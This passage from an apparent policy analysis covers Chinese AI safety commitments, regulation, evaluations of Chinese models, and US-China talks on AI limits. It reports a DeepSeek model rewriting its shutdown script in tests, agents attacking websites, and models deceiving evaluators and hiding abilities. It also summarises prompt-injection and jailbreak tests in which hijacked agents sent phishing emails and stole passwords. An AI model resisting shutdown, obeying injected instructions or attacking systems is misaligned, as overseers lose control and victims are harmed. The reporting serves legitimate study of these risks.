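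DeepSeek's tiers also depend on its competitors' models. Suppose that on an invented scale of cyber ability the strongest open-weight model scores 50, the best closed model 70 and DeepSeek's new model 55, which makes it L2. If Moonshot then releases an open-weight model that scores 60, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis or committee approval. This is partly reasonable because a weaker model adds little danger once anyone can download a stronger one, but it lets the least careful publisher decide when DeepSeek's extra checks begin. OpenAI's competitor clause has a similar weakness, though OpenAI must at least announce when it uses the clause.

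The comparison with closed models is more useful because it makes DeepSeek's strictest tier depend on how fast American companies advance. If they slowed down, the best closed model would stay at 70 for longer, and DeepSeek's models would reach that tier sooner. If they sped up, DeepSeek could publish more capable weights before reaching it.

Other Chinese developers have promised less. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that Alibaba lists principles such as reliability and human oversight, and that Tencent has a safety framework for data, algorithms and operations. Both have released models with reduced ability to assist cyberattacks, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Mint also reports that Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons.

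| Commitment | Thresholds | Outside checks | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 (Z.ai) | Each company sets its own red lines | Optional | Companies promise to withhold models that are too dangerous, but face no penalty if they don't |
| Industry alliance, December 2024 (17 companies) | None | None required | None |
| CnAISDA, July 2025 | Each company sets its own baselines | CAICT offers testing | None |
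| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | Yellow and red lines | Depends on the company that adopts it | Suspension, if a company adopts it |
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | Red lines based on expert judgement, and tiers based on rivals' models | Outside experts when necessary | DeepSeek withholds the weights |

### What Chinese law requires

Since 2023, companies have had to register the chatbots and image generators they offer to the Chinese public and test them for problems such as prohibited content and discrimination. *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter, says in its review of 2024 that the process resembles a licensing system. Companies had registered 302 systems by the end of that year.

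Chinese regulators have since added rules for particular uses. Companies must label AI-generated content, which makes it harder to pass off fake images and videos as real. Rules on human-like services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover companion chatbots and aim to protect users, especially children, from emotional dependence and manipulation. Regulators are also developing safeguards for AI agents. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls the Chinese system the most extensive and detailed in the world.

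These rules leave out most of the dangers that concern Amodei. No binding rule requires developers, before publishing a model's weights, to test whether it could help make a biological weapon or escape human control. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan says that regulation of frontier models does not require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on ethical researchers and timely reports to the government.

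Chinese officials acknowledge the dangers. The third version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee published in September 2026, warns that the most powerful models may bypass their safeguards and resist shutdown, according to Actualno. According to findings from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported by Reuters in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the framework also describes models deceiving evaluators and hiding their abilities, but it gives developers no mandatory duties based on what a model can do.

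Officials have put more work into testing for ordinary failures. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, says Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and prioritise them differently. China has not proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to.

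Sheehan says that China's regulations did not dramatically slow innovation. Chinese developers caught up considerably while registering and testing their services, which is evidence against the American claim that regulation in itself would lose the race. It is weaker evidence about a moratorium, which would stop training.

### How Chinese models perform in safety tests

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some covering capability and others security. In one security test, researchers gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to obey than agents based on the leading American models. The agents that obeyed sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords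 in a simulated environment.

CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. When testers used a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

CAISI has an interest in the result. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, and the Action Plan requires it to evaluate Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But anyone can download R1-0528 and repeat the tests, which makes the findings easier to check than claims about a closed model. The findings also concern a model from 2025. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind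 the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That estimate measures capability, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's safeguards had improved.

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, days before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. They had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

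The most important safety finding in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the results can't be used to compare safeguards between countries. The results show that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone gave it access and told it to. The simulated network had no active defenders, so it was an easier target than many real ones.

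Chinese testers have also found weaknesses. In July 2025 CAICT tested the safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, mainly when writing code. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often under attacks designed to elicit it. CAICT kept most results anonymous, so customers can't tell which models to avoid. It helps organise the companies' voluntary commitments and relies on their cooperation for its tests, so it has a reason not to embarrass them.

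According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia AI found in late 2026 that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 percent with them. Concordia co-wrote a framework for managing such behaviour, so it has an interest in drawing attention to it. But both figures come from the same model and tester, so they are better evidence about the filters than comparisons between companies would be.

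The Future of Life Institute, which favours regulation, assesses companies more broadly in its index. Seven independent experts, including one based in Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Grades run from F (0) to A (4.0).

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
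| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies scored well below the three American leaders, but some American companies were also weak on safety. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than xAI overall and better than Meta on current harms, a category that includes benchmark results, privacy, safety incidents and military use.

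The index depends heavily on what companies publish, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledges, and can't always distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek's grade for safety frameworks also predates its December policy.

Chinese developers publish very little about their safety tests. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 (3.6 percent) had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one by the day of release. Companies may have run tests without publishing them. SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American companies, which probably also release many minor models without safety reports. Its more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests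 covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

### Do shortages of chips and staff explain the gaps?

If Chinese developers have too few chips and researchers, they may use nearly all of them to catch up, leaving few for safety work. American restrictions would then make Chinese AI less safe even if they slowed it down. The leading American companies have far more compute, and DeepSeek is much smaller than Anthropic. Sheehan adds that technical research on frontier safety is newer in China, so developers may struggle to find experienced people even when they can afford them. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies release models hastily. This fits the explanation, though competition among them could also cause it.

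But the index grades don't follow resources closely. Alibaba is much larger and richer than Z.ai, which is on the Entity List, yet their scores are almost identical. xAI has some of the largest data centres in the world but scored lower than both. The three highest-scoring companies all have a great deal of compute, so having plenty of chips may help a company do well, but it doesn't ensure that the company is careful.

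Many of the missing precautions are also cheap. Once a company has run a test, publishing the results costs almost nothing. The American and British testers gave K3 ten attempts at the simulated network, with up to 100 million tokens each. A company that serves a model to the public can afford the total of at most a billion tokens. Other precautions cost more, such as trials that measure whether a model helps people do dangerous laboratory work, or the research needed to make a model resist attacks.

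No leading Chinese developer publishes how much of its compute or budget goes to safety, so outsiders can't check whether restrictions have reduced that share. DeepSeek published its policy two weeks after the November rule on remote access took effect, which shows that a shortage doesn't prevent a company from adopting rules. It should become clearer in 2027 whether a shortage prevents a company from testing thoroughly. If shortages do reduce safety work, Moonshot, which depends heavily on rented chips, will probably publish fewer tests or release models sooner after training than before.

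### Do open weights explain them?

Open weights come without the developer's filters, and Concordia's figures of 40 and 12 percent show how much protection those filters can provide. After its review, Moonshot can fix the Kimi models on its own service, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

American restrictions may have contributed to the choice to publish weights, since publishing lets a Chinese company that is short of chips reach foreign users without running the model for them. It also lets foreign customers who don't want to send their data to China run the model themselves. Beijing's ambition to spread Chinese AI abroad encourages the same choice. But the link to American restrictions is plausible rather than proven, because a developer with plenty of chips could also publish weights to win users.

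The evidence on whether US chip restrictions led Chinese companies to release open-weight models is mixed. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says that after ChatGPT appeared, many Chinese developers built their first models on Meta's open-weight Llama. Meta, the American company they were copying, faced no export controls. Actualno says that Chinese companies treated open releases partly as a way to catch up with American rivals. DeepSeek's stated reasons for open releases are academic research, economic innovation, and letting outsiders inspect its models. None of this shows how many companies would have kept their weights private without the restrictions.

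Open weights also explain only some of the test results. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before publishing its weights, although users can later train the refusals away. CAISI's jailbreaking figures suggest that DeepSeek had done this less well than the American developers. Alibaba and Tencent have taken a more durable precaution by reducing what some of their models can do in a cyberattack, but this may make those models less useful for defending networks.

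Under its policy, DeepSeek decides whether to release each model openly, which weakens the idea that Chinese companies have to publish everything. The policy will restrict DeepSeek little at first. If its models stay about eight months behind, most will fall below L3, and it can still publish their weights after the lower-tier checks.

### Do Chinese rules and company choices matter more?

Chinese developers seem to work hardest on the risks their government regulates. NIST's CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. This is consistent with Moonshot adapting the model to Chinese content rules. It also shows that Moonshot could control its model's answers when it had a strong reason to. Neither the government nor customers seem to have given it as strong a reason to stop K3 from helping with cyberattacks.

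The Future of Life Institute's reviewers similarly thought that Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation, and that leaving the most serious risks entirely to the government amounted to "complete passivity". If they are right, a Chinese law requiring tests for dangerous capabilities would probably improve safety more than a change in American chip policy. The voluntary commitments may lead to such a law. Singer notes that recommendations from the same industry alliance in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

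Companies' own choices also matter, because developers under the same laws behave differently. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments and answered the institute's survey, while DeepSeek did neither but has published a more detailed policy. In the United States, Anthropic and xAI also have very different scores in the index.

Rivalry with the United States could still influence Chinese regulation indirectly. Beijing might avoid strict rules on frontier models because it fears falling further behind, just as officials in Washington do. However, Singer attributes the missing red lines mainly to China's own economy, and in their commitments the companies don't cite American restrictions as a reason for leaving them out. Beijing's wish for growth and its fear of the United States would both favour lighter rules, so public evidence can't distinguish between the two motives.

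DeepSeek's December policy seems to have had several causes. Actualno attributes it to more capable agents and the government's new warnings about loss of control. Concordia's shutdown test came out about a week before the policy, so DeepSeek had probably begun work on the policy before then. Liu groups the policy with recent safety announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that American examples may have some influence in China.

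European law may have influenced DeepSeek too. The EU's AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and DeepSeek's four risk areas closely match the four in the EU's code of practice for those models. DeepSeek wants foreign businesses to use its models, and some of those businesses must comply with European law. This is an inference from the wording, but it suggests that access to a foreign market can give a Chinese developer a reason to adopt safety rules.

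## Whether the two governments can agree on limits while they compete

American companies could delay their models for longer if Chinese developers were delaying theirs too. In 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at summits in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They agreed to hold talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they did not agree to slow any developer down.

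### The record of 2026

The two governments have already reached one agreement on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), this was their first substantive joint statement on AI's security risks, and it was hard to get because Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk.

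At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The subject seems to have mattered less to Beijing at first, since it does not appear in *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), which the ministry published four days earlier. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that by September, Chinese officials wanted the AI talks to be a main result of the next summit. Washington had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. It also wanted to complain about distillation.

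Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also lead the trade talks, held the first session of the AI dialogue in late September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the accounts each government published after the Washington summit that week. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text is almost identical but uses "AI" throughout. Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the American title doesn't limit the talks to systems far more capable than people.

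Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips. The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more than those from September. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua did not mention guardrails, military AI or chips.

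The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from a weaker source, a summary by the news aggregator BigGo Finance titled *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first limit would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the launch of an operation. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans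 in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Xi's general statement about human control is compatible with Bessent's description but doesn't confirm it.

At the same gathering, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. This is consistent with his talk of joint guardrails, because a deal between two presidents leaves each in charge of his own country's companies. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks with China while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

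As of early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month. Reuters expected them to address tariff cuts and the tariff truce there. An earlier G20 meeting, an innovation summit around the start of September, had moved away from limits on AI. The United States and China both signed the Carolina Principles there, which discourage rules written specifically for AI.

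### AI safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed "AI safety in parallel" as a way for the two countries to reduce risks without a treaty. Each government would make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and the two would share some of what they learn. Sheehan thinks a binding agreement with real force is probably out of reach for now, so he treats one as a bonus.

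Officials would warn each other about new threats and share methods for finding dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Researchers and former officials would discuss less sensitive subjects in unofficial meetings, known as Track II dialogues. The United States could contribute its longer experience in safety research, and China could contribute its experience in registering and testing AI services.

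Through the exchanges, each government would also learn how seriously the other takes the danger. Sheehan argues that without information, leaders will assume their rival is ignoring safety in order to win. A Chinese official who claims to take a risk "very seriously" might be lying, but an American expert can often tell from a long technical discussion whether the Chinese side has worked on it. Sheehan calls this confidence in the other side's understanding, as opposed to trust in its intentions.

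That kind of confidence could lower the fear that makes both sides hurry, but it would not be enough to sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each competitor holds back only because it can see the other doing so. Washington could know that Chinese engineers understand a risk without knowing whether they delayed a model because of it.

Supporters of a verified slowdown want each side to be able to check the other's conduct. Amodei's third stage, for example, ends with limits on the speed of development. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Venice in September 2024 to discuss how governments could enforce red lines on AI development. A verified agreement could justify a much longer delay than parallel efforts could, but it would fail if either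 side refused inspection.

Parrack and ChinaTalk argue instead that the United States could slow down alone for a while, because it has more compute and Chinese developers partly depend on its models. Both this approach and Sheehan's can begin without Beijing's consent. They also complement each other, because an American company that delays a model could use the time to develop tests, and Washington could then share some of them. A government would need a verified agreement mainly to slow down for longer than its lead allows.

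Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du set the lowest requirements for cooperation in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). They argue that Washington can cooperate on containing cyber incidents without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down. They reason that an attack by an AI agent can spread through software and suppliers that both countries use.

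### What each side could verify

| Possible limit | What the other side could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on open-weight models | The published model, which anyone can test | Whether the developer tested it before release |
| Safeguards on closed models | The version that customers use | Stronger versions inside the company |
| Reporting of incidents | Attacks with victims abroad | Failures that stay inside a laboratory |
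| Humans in military decisions | Published doctrine and some exercises | A software setting that removes the human |
| Pace of training | Chip purchases, power use and new data centres | How a data centre divides its chips between training and serving customers |

American evaluators can test many Chinese models without permission, as they did with DeepSeek's. Chinese evaluators cannot examine the weights of Claude or GPT, and neither model is sold in China. It would therefore be harder for China to check American safeguards than for the United States to check Chinese ones. Counting compute would be difficult for both governments. Washington has some records of Nvidia's sales but must estimate Huawei's output.

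Military commitments are the hardest to check, because the same drone can fly with or without a human approving its targets. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is also hard to check, but each government has its own reason to comply, since neither wants a faulty program to start a war. Governments can agree on such limits fairly easily, but such agreements are little evidence that either would accept a limit it disliked.

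Verification of a slowdown wouldn't have to be perfect. If both countries agreed to develop AI at half speed and China secretly continued at full speed, China would gain half a month on the United States each month and need 14 months to close a seven-month lead. If inspectors caught the violation after six months, the American lead would have shrunk to four months. If the United States had cheated instead, its lead would have grown to ten months in the same period.

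A longer lead lets the United States accept weaker inspection, but China is behind and has no lead to protect it if the United States cheats. This reasoning assumes steady progress. If AI systems did most AI research, a few months of cheating could matter far more, and both sides would want evaluators inside the laboratories.

### Whether safety knowledge also helps capabilities

A method for testing whether a model can design a pathogen can also show a developer how to bring out that ability. Sheehan therefore wants officials to weigh a technique's effect on safety against its effect on capability. He writes that the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. His figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure either effect that precisely in advance.

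Whether such an exchange is worthwhile also depends on how bad officials think a Chinese victory would be. If they think it would be as bad as a disaster, as Bessent seems to, they gain nothing from making a winning Chinese system safer. But they gain from the exchange if a Chinese developer that comes second could still cause a disaster, for example by publishing a model that criminals use to attack American hospitals. Sheehan's argument is therefore strongest for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a weaker model can do serious harm.

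Some knowledge is much safer to share than the rest. A warning that agents have escaped a test environment in a certain way helps other laboratories fix the same weakness and adds little to their models' abilities. Training methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably are riskier to share, because they also make it a better product. When a technical exchange seems too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing general approaches to testing.

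Trump seems wary of sharing. After the September summit, he said that a country in the lead does not share its advances, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which relied on the Russian state broadcaster RT. But useful knowledge can come from China too. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that an open model from Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July.

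### Whether Washington could trade export controls for restraint

Sheehan opposes trading looser chip controls for Chinese safety measures. He thinks safety work changes too quickly for a government to do it well if it agreed only reluctantly, as a concession. He also thinks the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want to discuss chips. Amodei also wants to keep the controls in place during negotiations.

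In the 2025 truce, the United States and China each suspended some controls in exchange for the other doing the same. Each government could easily see whether the other had kept its word, and could restore its restrictions if not. A promise to test models carefully is much harder to check, and if a company published a dangerous model's weights, Washington could not undo the release by restoring chip controls it had suspended.

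Chips are also less useful for bargaining if Beijing doesn't want them. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s. But ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for large numbers of them to use in data centres abroad, so Chinese companies want American chips even if their government discourages purchases at home. The November rule gives Washington control over much of that supply.

A narrower trade might therefore be more practical. Washington could license Chinese companies to rent compute abroad if they tested their models for specific dangers and shared the results. The data centres would be outside China, so the United States could cut off any company that broke the terms. This would partly answer Sheehan's objection, because companies would have to meet these conditions to keep their access. But Beijing might reject the arrangement as American supervision of Chinese companies,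 and Washington would still be helping those companies build stronger models.

Trump has also weakened his own position by linking chips to trade and diplomacy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan a Decent Peace at the Trump Xi Summit* cites a Reuters report, published shortly after the Beijing summit, that Washington had cleared H200 sales to about ten buyers, and discusses the sales alongside aircraft and soybean deals. Before Shenzhen, Trump put off tougher chip limits because, he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". He also suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. Beijing has less reason to offer restraint in exchange for chips it may get anyway.

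Timing could matter even if the two governments don't trade concessions. Xiao recommends avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. In November Washington imposed new restrictions just before the leaders met, yet Xi still called for coordination on AI safety. This suggests that new controls don't prevent talks, though they may make them less productive.

Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that AI safety talks had probably become less likely. She blamed the scandal over Nvidia chips and the dispute inside Trump's cabinet, which left Chinese officials unsure whom to talk to. Some analysts think the MATCH bill, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, is a much more serious provocation to Beijing than the November rule.

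### Whether the companies would follow

Beijing could enforce a limit on its companies more easily than Washington could. Chinese regulators already register and test AI services, and could add tests for dangerous abilities. The White House accord on AI is voluntary, and so are the cybersecurity reviews of frontier models that Trump set up in June. By early September the government had not published the criteria for those reviews.

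Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that Chinese officials were concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models sufficiently. A blog affiliated with Chinese state media insisted that any limits apply equally to both countries' models. If Washington relied on its laboratories to police themselves, Beijing could reasonably ask what would happen when one stopped.

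An American law like the one Amodei proposes would settle that question and also protect each company from being overtaken by a domestic rival. With the Democrats about to control Congress, Trump may find it harder to deliver what he promises Xi. The new Congress could pass stricter safety rules, stricter chip controls, or both. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations to become more "tit-for-tat" once the new Congress meets in January.

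Even a simple incident channel depends on the companies, because a government can't warn another about an incident that the developer hasn't noticed or reported. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and researchers know most about frontier risks while governments have the power to act. According to Chen, agents built by OpenAI took over a German website in the spring of 2026 and used it as a bulletin board, and the public learned of it only in September, when Reuters reported it. Xiao suggests starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies, which could later develop into a fuller crisis system.

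### What would count as Chinese reciprocity

Reciprocity means more than Chinese safety work. If Beijing tightened its rules only because it feared losing control of its own models, that would reduce the danger and fit Sheehan's proposal, but it wouldn't show that American restraint had influenced China. Evidence of reciprocity would have to be costly to China and connected to something the United States had done, such as:

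- a warning from Beijing about a serious failure in a Chinese laboratory before victims or journalists revealed it, especially after a similar American warning
- a rule requiring Chinese developers to test for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before publishing weights, introduced after a comparable American law
- outside evaluators from both countries testing each other's models before release
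- a Chinese developer delaying a model while American companies delayed comparable ones, although it had enough compute to continue.

A delayed release would be easy to misread in 2027, because the November rule may delay Chinese models anyway. If Moonshot took a year to release its next flagship, the most likely reason would be a chip shortage. DeepSeek's new policy is a better test because it may require the company to withhold the weights of a model that matches the best closed ones. But DeepSeek could also withhold them to make more money from its paid service. Delaying the online service too would be stronger evidence of restraint.

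Governments can easily give speeches about human control and attend meetings, so these are weak evidence of commitment. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Straits Times that a key test of the summits is whether officials turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China would look for similar evidence from the United States, such as a binding safety law or an American laboratory withholding a profitable model under an agreement.

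The incident channel will probably provide the earliest evidence of whether the two governments can agree on limits, because a government gives up much less by reporting a failure than by delaying a model. If the channel is working and a year passes without a report from Beijing, either Chinese laboratories aren't finding such failures or Beijing isn't passing them on. American officials could distinguish the two by checking whether they had independently traced any attacks to Chinese models during that year.
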